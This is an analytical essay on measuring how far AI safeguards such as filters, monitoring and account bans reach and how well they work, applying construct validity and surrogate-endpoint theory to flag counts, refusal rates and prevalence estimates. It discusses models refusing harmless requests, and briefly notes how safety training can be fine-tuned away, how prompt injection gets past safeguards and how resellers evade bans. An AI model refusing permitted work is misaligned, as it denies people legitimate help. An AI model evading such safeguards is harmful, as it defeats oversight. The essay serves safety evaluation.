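# Measuring how far AI safeguards reach and how well they work

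## What does it mean for a safeguard to reach a deployment?

AI safeguards are measures meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system while people use it. Most of these systems run on general-purpose models, which are large neural networks that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and then offer in many products, for uses such as writing, programming, medical questions and companionship. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and add others around it. Content filters are programs, usually classifiers, that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as disallowed. Monitoring means checking conversations or the actions of AI agents for misuse or misbehaviour, either as they happen or afterwards. Account bans and alerts to parents are also safeguards.

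How much protection a safeguard gives depends on how well it works where it is on and how much of the relevant use takes place there. People easily confuse the two. A filter that stops nine in ten dangerous requests does nothing about requests that people send to a copy of the model without the filter.

### One model, many deployments

A deployment is one way of putting a model to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges deployments by how much access outsiders get. With hosted access, people can use the model only through a particular application, such as a chatbot on a phone. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model, and some developers also let API customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's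 R1, are at the open end of the scale. Their weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, are free to download, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

Commercial arrangements complicate what it means for a safeguard to reach a deployment. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a supply chain with a developer, a host that runs the model on its servers and an application provider that builds the product. OpenAI filled all three roles for ChatGPT. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosted it and offered it to application developers. Duolingo built Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, using OpenAI's GPT-4. A person who runs an open-weight model at home needs no outside host.

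The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards against severe misuse into five groups: limits on a model's knowledge, training that shapes its behaviour, detection and intervention, control over who gets access, and support for defences elsewhere in society. A safeguard's reach depends on whether it is in the model's weights or in the service around the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data, or training a model to refuse, changes the weights, so every copy of those weights has the effect. Filters, monitors, identity checks and account bans are part of the service, so a downloaded copy of the model comes without them.

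Suppose an open-weight model runs in three places. In the developer's own chat app, it has its trained refusals, a filter on inputs and outputs, and staff who review flagged conversations. A small company runs the same weights on rented servers for a tutoring app without a filter, so only the trained refusals remain. A hobbyist has a third copy on a home computer and has fine-tuned the refusals away, which takes little effort. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training. Fine-tuning can also reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that did this with fewer than 100 examples.

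Uneven protection can also be deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum describes model versions with weaker refusals for safety researchers, or with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens for medical researchers whose identity the developer has verified. It also suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may be better for users who handle classified information. A deployment without a given safeguard may therefore be well run, but it still has to count as lacking that safeguard.

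### The terms, and a worked example

Reach is the share of relevant use, across all deployments, in which a safeguard is on. Effectiveness is how much less harm occurs where the safeguard is on than would have occurred there without it.

A share is a count of harms or flags divided by the total amount of use, called the denominator. Prevalence is the share of conversations, users or outputs that have a given property in a given period, so it depends on which unit is counted. If 2,000 of 10 million conversations in March contained a request for help with fraud, the prevalence is 0.02% of conversations. If those 2,000 conversations came from 500 of one million users, it is 0.05% of users.

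The sensitivity of a filter, or any other detector, is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A filter that blocks 900 of 1,000 risky requests has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also blocks 10,000 of a million harmless requests, its specificity is 99%. A stricter setting usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The Frontier Model Forum lists refusals of harmless questions and slower responses as drawbacks of high sensitivity, which engineers call recall. A developer may well choose a different setting for each product. Sensitivity also varies with the people using the product. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. A single figure for a filter is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which deployment it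 describes.

With these terms the overall protection that a safeguard gives is a sum over deployments:

**overall protection = Σ (share of risky requests × reach × share caught)**

For each deployment, we multiply its share of all risky requests by the fraction of those requests for which the safeguard is on and by the safeguard's sensitivity in that deployment. The figures below are invented.

| Deployment | Share of risky requests | Filter on | Caught where on | Caught, as share of all risky requests |
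|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 60% | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| API | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| Self-hosted copies | 10% | 0% | none | 0% |
| All deployments | 100% | 75% | 88% | 66% |

Reach is 60% plus half of 30%, or 75%. Of every 100 risky requests, 75 pass through the filter, which catches 66 of them, or 88%. Overall protection is therefore 66%, well below the 90% that the developer could truthfully quote for its app.

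Out of every hundred risky requests, 34 get through. The filter misses nine of these, six in the app and three in the API, and the other 25 are never filtered. Improving the classifier would therefore help less here than extending filtering to more requests. Raising sensitivity in the consumer app from 90% to 95% would block three more requests per hundred, while turning on the existing API filter for the other half of the API's risky requests would block twelve more.

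The choice of denominator can make reach and protection look higher. A developer that counts only its own services leaves out the self-hosted copies and gets a reach of 83% (75 out of 90) and a protection of 73% (66 out of 90). Both figures are correct for those services. Counting all requests instead of only risky ones makes reach look even higher. Suppose the app handles 85% of all traffic, the API 14% and self-hosted copies 1%, with the filter again on for half of the API traffic. Reach is then 92%, because harmless use is concentrated where the filter is on.

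Each deployment's share of risky requests can also change, because people with bad intentions can move. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If, in the invented example, ten of every hundred risky requests moved from the consumer app to self-hosted copies, overall protection would fall from 66% to 57% without any change to a filter. The developer would find 11% fewer risky requests on its own services and might mistake that for progress. Misusers can also move within a single deployment. If a filter is on for half of the API's traffic but misusers have gathered among the customers without it, the filter reaches less than half of the API's risky requests.

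The formula counts requests, and a person can send more than one. Against a filter that stops 90% of attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once if each attempt is independent. Real attempts are not quite independent, since attackers learn from failure and filters may have consistent blind spots. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, succeeded about half the time within ten attempts against major models released up to July 2025. If attempts were independent, that would correspond to a defence that blocks about 93% of individual attempts.

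Catching 66% of risky requests does not necessarily reduce harm by 66%. Someone whose request is caught may find the same material with a search engine or another model, and many of the missed requests lead to no harm.

### Why direct measurement fails

Filling in the formula with real numbers requires knowing where risky requests go, whether the safeguard was on for each, and whether it caught them. Measuring effectiveness also requires knowing what happened next. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, similarly divides the information that arises after release into three kinds: who has built a model into which applications, how people use those applications, and what harm follows. Different parties hold each kind, and no party holds all three.

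Much AI use is private. Stein and colleagues point out that people expect confidentiality and may type personal details into their prompts, and that application developers expect discretion from the company that hosts their model. Hosts may still process anonymised traffic for safety purposes. Some use leaves no record to examine because the provider has agreed to zero data retention, which means it processes a customer's data without storing it. Developers cannot see how self-hosted copies of their models are used, and Stein and colleagues observe that collecting usage data at scale would be difficult where the hosts are individuals and small firms using their own hardware.

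Full access to every log would not be enough to establish a filter's sensitivity (the share of serious misuse attempts it catches), because such attempts are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious attempt, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 37% chance of finding none. To collect 100 true cases, the reviewer would have to read about a million conversations, and even then an observed sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Reading only the conversations the filter flagged takes far less work, but it leaves out the cases the filter missed.

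Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a true case. Bengio and colleagues give several examples of prompts without a settled right answer. A question about the weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies could come from a student, an official or an attacker. It takes a doctor, and some time, to judge whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a history of falls. People disagree on how a family should weigh euthanasia for a comatose relative. Labels also depend on whether reviewers judge conversations singly or together. In another of their examples, a user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in the next which of its wires have to touch. Each question alone looks like it is about a repair, so a reviewer who labels single conversations will mark both as harmless and count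 a filter as correct for letting them pass.

The table below shows what each party can observe. It draws on two accounts of the supply chain, one by Stein and Dunlop and one by Stein and colleagues.

| Party | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Stored traffic and filter decisions on their own services | Self-hosted copies; what users do afterwards |
| Business customers | Their own settings and their own users' activity | How the same model behaves in other companies' products |
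| Users | Their own conversations, refusals and some consequences | Which filters or monitors are on; other people's use |
| Outside researchers | Public sources, donated conversations, test accounts, downloadable models | Private logs; most internal test results |
| Regulators | What companies volunteer or the law compels, such as incident reports | Routine usage, unless they have powers to request it |

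Developers have the widest view in this table, but Stein and Dunlop stress that even they have only partial information. Most companies already have some facts they could disclose, such as how many customers use a model, but they tend to lack information that requires separate investigation, such as how an application has affected people. The people affected may not be users. For example, a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected on a language model's advice may never learn that a model was involved.

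Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 report that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices "remains limited". They say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk and how consistently companies apply them, two questions that roughly correspond to effectiveness and reach. For technical safeguards, they list the scarcity of evidence across diverse real-world uses among the key challenges for policymakers, and add that developers differ widely in how much they share. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how quickly models and attacks change, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data on them in time.

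This finding is about published research, and the 2026 report covers work that appeared before December 2025. Developers may know more than they have released. A lack of evidence also doesn't mean that safeguards fail. The report rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though it notes that some attacks defeat them. Both can be true because a filter can catch most of what testers send it while nobody outside the company knows how much live traffic passes through it. But good test results are weak grounds for confidence about live use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

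## When is an observable indicator a valid proxy?

Developers cannot observe how much harm a safeguard prevents, so they publish things they can count, such as banned accounts, blocked requests, refusals and test scores. Each is a proxy, which people measure in place of something they cannot observe. Social scientists have long had the same problem with intelligence and social class, and medical statisticians have it whenever a trial is too short to count deaths. Both groups have worked out conditions a proxy should meet, and most of these apply to safeguards.

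### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social scientists' approach to computer science. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from things they can. The inference rests on assumptions, such as that income and status go together, which is false for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Construct validity is how well measurements capture the intended construct, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree.

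Jacobs and Wallach give an example close to the problem of counting misuse. COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests leave out crimes police never learn of, include false arrests and depend on how police behave. A flag from a misuse detector is similar because it depends on both what the user does and whether anyone is monitoring. Jacobs and Wallach also discuss hospital programmes that used the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. In much the same way, a business customer will look well behaved if nobody monitors its traffic.

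Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The right-hand column of the table applies each to a safeguard indicator.

| Aspect | Question | Demand on an indicator such as a flag count |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A sudden tenfold jump needs an explanation before anyone relies on it |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A claim about a model has to include API and self-hosted use, not only the app |
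| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? | Flags should rise when reviewers find more misuse in random samples |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | Flags should not simply follow the number of reviewers |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Products with more fraud flags should have more confirmed fraud victims |
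| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded expectations? | Harmful replies should increase when a filter fails for a day |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Rewarding staff for fewer flags should not lead them to loosen the detector |

Agreement between indicators can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores based on arrests, because they all share the same fault. Two filters trained on the same labelled examples may likewise agree while missing the same requests.

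Reliability is a separate requirement. Repeated measurements of something that has not changed should give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as graders, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. More data reduces only random errors. A detector that always misses fraud requests in Swahili is reliable on that point, but running it on more conversations will not correct the error. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has had little attention in AI evaluation.

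### Surrogate endpoints

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients, such as survival. Surrogates are attractive because they can shorten trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of breast cancer patients in which it takes about six years for a fifth to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths could finish in about half the time.

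Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for such substitutes. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. In practice this requires that the surrogate capture the whole relationship between the two:

**λ(t; S, Z) = λ(t; S)**

Here λ is the rate at which the true endpoint occurs at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment. Once we know S, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve our prediction of the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, add that the surrogate must predict the true endpoint, and that any effect of treatment on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the true endpoint.

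For a safeguard, let Z be whether a filter is on, S the number of harmful replies an app gives, and the true endpoint the harm people suffer. Prentice's condition then requires that two groups of users who received the same number of harmful replies cause the same harm, whether or not the filter was on. Displacement violates this condition when blocked users get the material elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 users a month would get a harmful reply without the filter and 200 get one with it. If 400 of the 800 blocked users get the same material from a self-hosted model, the app's own figures show an 80% reduction in harmful replies, but the reduction across all deployments is 40%, from 1,000 to 600.

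Drug trials have shown similar gaps between indicators and outcomes. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an estimate that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%, although the statistical uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be much smaller. A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death, but that later trials linked to more cardiac deaths. The same could happen with a safeguard. If an app alerts parents whenever a teenager mentions suicide, some teenagers may stop mentioning it, and the number of flagged conversations would fall while fewer teenagers got help.

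A proxy can correlate with an outcome without showing whether a safeguard improves that outcome. Buyse and colleagues discuss women who had drug treatment before breast cancer surgery. Those with no detectable cancer left after the drugs went on to have relapses and other adverse events at less than half the rate of the rest. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this measure explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. The measure therefore predicted which patients would do well but was almost useless for predicting which treatments would work. Similarly, accounts with many flags may well commit more fraud, but that doesn't mean a safeguard that halves flags also halves fraud. To establish that, researchers would need to measure how several safeguard changes each affect both flags and fraud.

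Buyse and colleagues give a reason for the discrepancy: people act on the surrogate. Doctors may treat a patient more aggressively if cancer remains after the first treatment, which changes the survival that the surrogate was supposed to predict. Similarly, when an AI provider bans flagged accounts, a flag may look like a poor predictor of harm because the ban prevented the harm.

Prentice's conditions are hard to meet even in medicine. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls them conceptually important but of limited practical use. AI providers seldom measure the true endpoint, so for them the conditions are mainly useful as a list of ways an indicator can go wrong.

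### The flag-count formula

The simplest indicator is the number of conversations that a detector correctly flags as misuse:

**flags = conversations × misuse rate × reach × sensitivity**

Suppose 0.1% of one million conversations involve misuse, which makes 1,000 cases. With 50% reach, the detector runs on 500 of them, and with 80% sensitivity, it flags 400. Now suppose it flags 800 the next month.

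| What changed | Cases of misuse | Flags | Unflagged misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Misuse rate doubled to 0.2% | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Reach doubled to 100% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Conversations doubled to two million | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The developer sees 800 flags in each of the last three rows, but unflagged misuse is six times as high when misuse doubles as when reach doubles. The flag count alone cannot distinguish these cases because it depends on four unknowns, which are traffic, the misuse rate, reach and sensitivity. Publishing the number of conversations would show whether growth in traffic explains the rise, but the number of flags per conversation would still be the product of the other three. Better sensitivity alone cannot explain the rise, because even a perfect detector would flag only 500 cases if nothing else changed. A steady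 count can be just as uninformative, since there would still be 400 flags if misuse doubled and reach fell by half.

Real counts also contain false flags. At a specificity of 99.9%, the detector in the starting example would flag about 500 harmless conversations, more than the 400 it flags correctly. A developer therefore has to correct for detector error before using the formula.

The chat platform Discord (2026) likewise cautions that its enforcement figures may reflect better detection, users' reporting habits and policy changes as well as the underlying activity.

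### Bans, blocks, refusals and benchmark scores

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The table compares this figure with those in the company's reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
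|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year. Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts or a breakdown by reason alongside these figures, so the misuse rate cannot be calculated from them. More people may have broken the rules, or Anthropic may have caught more of those who did. The rules behind the count have also changed. The August 2025 report mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, while the next one adds the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so a ban may have nothing to do with harmful content. But that wording predates the jump in 2026, so it cannot explain the jump by itself. The higher success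 rate of appeals suggests that more of the new bans were mistakes, though reviewers may also have become more lenient, and people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

A share would be more informative than a total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. But revenue is a poor measure of harm, because one large customer in an unsupported country could account for more revenue than thousands of small fraudsters.

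Anthropic's child-safety figures have become easier to interpret because the company now splits them by detection method. It sent 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. Over the same period, it added classifiers to its description of its methods, which had mentioned only matching uploads against known images. For the first half of 2026, it lists 15,079 reports, including 12,614 from matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. If Anthropic keeps publishing this split, readers will be able to follow one method over time. The figure for the second half of 2025 has no such split, and both 2025 figures count pieces of content instead of reports, so readers cannot compare them directly with the 2026 total.

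A count of blocked requests does not measure how many were dangerous. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, but the company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity and could not be certain that anyone involved intended harm. Its newer models also restrict a wider range of biology questions, so blocks could increase as scientists switch to those models, even if the scientists' aims stay the same. Readers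 also cannot work out a rate from the published cases. Anthropic says in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel.

A refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion, but gives no rate for these refusals. Suppose OpenAI published a refusal rate for all requests, and 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful. A model that refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones has a refusal rate of 1.9%. If it starts refusing 3% of harmless requests, the rate roughly doubles to 3.9%, even though the model refuses no more harmful requests than before. Developers can avoid this problem by testing on prompts already known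 to be harmful. The refusal rate then estimates sensitivity, at least for prompts like those in the test, but does not measure reach.

A high benchmark score generally doesn't show how much real use has the tested safeguards or how well they work there, because the tester chooses the prompts and decides which safeguards are on. OpenAI's risk metrics include output quality scores, performance differences between demographic groups, and the frequency of flagged outputs. OpenAI adds that risk scores may need ongoing validation because fine-tuning can change a system's behaviour, and that a risk acceptable in one product may be high in another.

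Sometimes a benchmark cannot include the harm it is meant to measure. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain that US law forbids generating child sexual abuse material, even to test a safeguard. Developers either test substitute concepts or avoid such tests. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate pictures of blond people and of people in glasses, and the models could then produce blond people in glasses, a combination absent from the training data. This is good evidence that removing every example of a forbidden combination may not stop a model from producing it, but it does not show how often a particular commercial generator would produce illegal images.

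### Goodhart's law

All these indicators become less trustworthy when someone has a reason to change them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that an indicator tends to lose its link with what it measures once people use it as a target. There is usually more than one way to change an indicator, and the easiest may not reduce the harm. A safety team told to halve its 400 flags could prevent misuse, or it could lower the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 40%. Lowering the sensitivity is quicker, but all 1,000 cases of misuse would still happen.

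In one well-documented case, many US school districts used changes in pupils' test scores to judge teachers and decide whether to keep them. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools responded by manipulating scores and that teachers narrowed their lessons to what was on the test.

The people whose behaviour a developer measures may be trying to evade its safeguards, which can make an indicator misleading. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that give AI companies in China access to Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell there. The companies use Claude's answers to train their own models. The resellers spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which had more than 20,000, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. Anthropic treats this as an enforcement problem, but it also makes the number of bans a poor measure of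 success. Banning that whole network would add more than 20,000 to the count but might stop nobody, and if the operator replaced the accounts, banning the replacements would look like further progress.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping at least one measure that nobody has an incentive to improve, such as a review of randomly sampled conversations by people whose pay and targets do not depend on the result.

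### Four tests for a proxy

How good a proxy has to be depends on the claim it supports. The most demanding claims are about amounts, such as how many cases of misuse occurred, and they require the proxy to equal the true amount. The count of 400 flags fails this test because there were 1,000 cases. A developer that knows its safeguard's reach (0.5) and sensitivity (0.8) can recover the true count by dividing 400 by both.

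To support a claim that misuse is falling, an indicator only has to move in the same direction as misuse. If reach and sensitivity stay constant, flags will rise and fall with misuse even though they capture only 40% of it. But suppose misuse grows from 1,000 to 1,500 cases while customers move to unmonitored services, reducing reach from 50% to 30%. The detector then flags 360 cases, down from 400, and the developer wrongly reports that misuse fell by 10%.

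An indicator used to compare products or companies must rank them in the same order as the quantity it stands for. For example, a coding tool with 1,000 cases of misuse, 30% reach and 80% sensitivity would produce 240 flags. A chat app with 500 cases, full reach and the same sensitivity would produce 400. A manager who assigns reviewers by flag count would send most of them to the chat app, which has half as much misuse. The hospital programmes made this kind of mistake when they ranked patients by cost.

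The remaining test is stability, meaning that the proxy keeps its relationship to the harm when conditions change. Buyse and colleagues give an example from advanced colorectal cancer. When patients had few further treatments available, a drug's effect on the time until the cancer progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. The figure was 46% in a later analysis that covered more trials and a period with more treatments. A new model, a wider set of rules or an influx of users who write in another language could weaken a safeguard indicator in the same way. Developers can check for one source of instability by running the old and new versions of a detector on the same traffic for a few weeks, which separates a change in the detector from a change in behaviour. Changes in the users are harder to handle. Someone who validated an indicator on chat conversations in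 2025 would have to compare it with reviewed cases again before using it for AI agents in 2026.

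## What can a developer's own logs show?

A developer's logs hold the conversations on its own services and usually a record of what each safeguard did in them. The developer can count some things directly, such as the share of requests that went through a filter. But nobody can read every conversation, so the developer has to estimate how many involve misuse or a user in crisis. These estimates are difficult mainly because such cases are rare.

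### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how many of last week's 10 million conversations contained a request for help with fraud. It must first decide what counts as such a request. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that was written for test logs but also suits user traffic. The developer starts with a broad question, reads example transcripts to find where it is ambiguous, and gradually turns it into a rubric, a written set of conditions for deciding each case. The rubric might exclude questions about how phishing emails work but include a request to write one in a bank's name. It also has to settle cases in between, such as a user who wants a phishing email and says it is for training bank staff.

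The developer must also choose what to count, such as messages, conversations or users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. Pinterest counts views rather than posts because a single post may get millions of views or none.

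The developer then draws conversations at random, each with the same chance of selection. If reviewers read 20,000 and find 30 requests for help with fraud, the estimated prevalence is 0.15%, or 15,000 conversations that week. Because the estimate is based on only 30 cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 10,000 to 20,000.

People can do the grading, but a language model is much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that switching from people to a model made Pinterest's labelling about 15 times faster and cut its cost by more than 90%. The developer has to check the model's labels against human ones, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend doing this on cases that weren't used to write the rubric. Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels before it launches a measurement, and keeps checking afterwards.

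If the log also records what the filter did, the same sample can be used to estimate reach and sensitivity. Suppose a larger sample turns up 100 confirmed requests for help with fraud. The filter was on for 80 of them and blocked 68. Its reach among risky requests is 80%, its sensitivity is 85% (68 of 80), and it stopped 68% of the risky requests in the log. None of these figures covers traffic that wasn't logged.

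Developers often have flagged conversations to hand and may use them instead of a random sample. These conversations can establish the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but not prevalence, because they leave out the cases the detector missed. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 flagged conversations and confirm 3,000, so precision is 60%. If the detector catches 90% of cases, there were about 3,300 in total, and if it catches 20%, there were 15,000.

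### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind. The last column shows the number of people, which Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated from ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
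|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI says it wrote detailed guides describing sensitive conversations, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and based its measurements on tests, real conversations and user research. It calls the figures an initial analysis that may change substantially. Because the conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result, and later figures may not be comparable with these. The post gives no sample size, margin of error or error rates for the grading.

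The categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, since only the one for messages includes implicit signs. We can't tell from a weekly share how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total is somewhere in between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by following anonymised accounts over time.

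These percentages estimate how many users may need help, which is the denominator for calculating what share of them received it. They don't measure any safeguard, so OpenAI's claim in the same post that ChatGPT's responses improved needs separate evidence.

A grader's false flags also accumulate when a developer counts users instead of messages. Suppose a grader reads single messages and wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 messages a week has about a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag that week. That is more than the 0.15% in the table, so even a grader this accurate could produce a figure of that size when no user was in danger. OpenAI does not specify in its post whether its grader reads messages, conversations or a user's whole week.

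### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Medical screening has the same problem, and Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have the disease. Their correction follows from the two ways of testing positive. Some people have the disease and the test detects it, and others are healthy but get a false positive:

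**observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)**

Solving for the true prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 208 of 221 infections (a sensitivity of 94.1%) and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people (a specificity of 96.9%). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the original figure. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a prevalence near zero or several times higher. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only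 32 people.

The correction matters even more for OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. **The next table uses assumed error rates because OpenAI's post doesn't include any.** Sensitivity is 80% throughout, and the number of people is again based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | below zero, so impossible | none |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
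| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1.0 million |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.4 million |
| 100% | 0.19% | 1.5 million |

Between the second and third rows, specificity changes by 0.05 percentage points and the estimate doubles. The true figure could also be higher than the published one, because a grader with very few false positives still misses one case in five. An estimate below zero is impossible and, as Edwards and colleagues explain, means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed figure. If the grader flagged 0.15% of users, it can't have flagged more than 0.15% of the users it should not have flagged, so its specificity for users must be at least 99.85%, leaving aside sampling error.

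Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected figures on its internal dashboards. Its rule of thumb, according to Dobi and colleagues, is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. By that rule, a developer with a measured prevalence of 0.15% would have to correct it unless specificity were above 99.985%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They stress that the margin of error must include uncertainty about the grader as well as the sample. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled answers narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be precise enough for a benchmark on which a model scores 30%, but it is far too wide for a prevalence of 0.15%. To estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1%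 to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to check about 100,000 harmless conversations.

There is a cheaper way, and it makes use of the flagged pile. The share of users who are both flagged and true cases equals the observed prevalence times the grader's precision, so:

**true prevalence = observed × precision / sensitivity**

In the table, a specificity of 99.9% corresponds to a precision of 33%, and 99.95% to a precision of 67%. Experts could tell these two cases apart by reviewing 200 randomly chosen flagged users, which would measure precision to within about seven percentage points. OpenAI acknowledges it accepts some false positives to find more true cases, so publishing the precision of its flags would be an easy way to make the 0.15% figure more informative.

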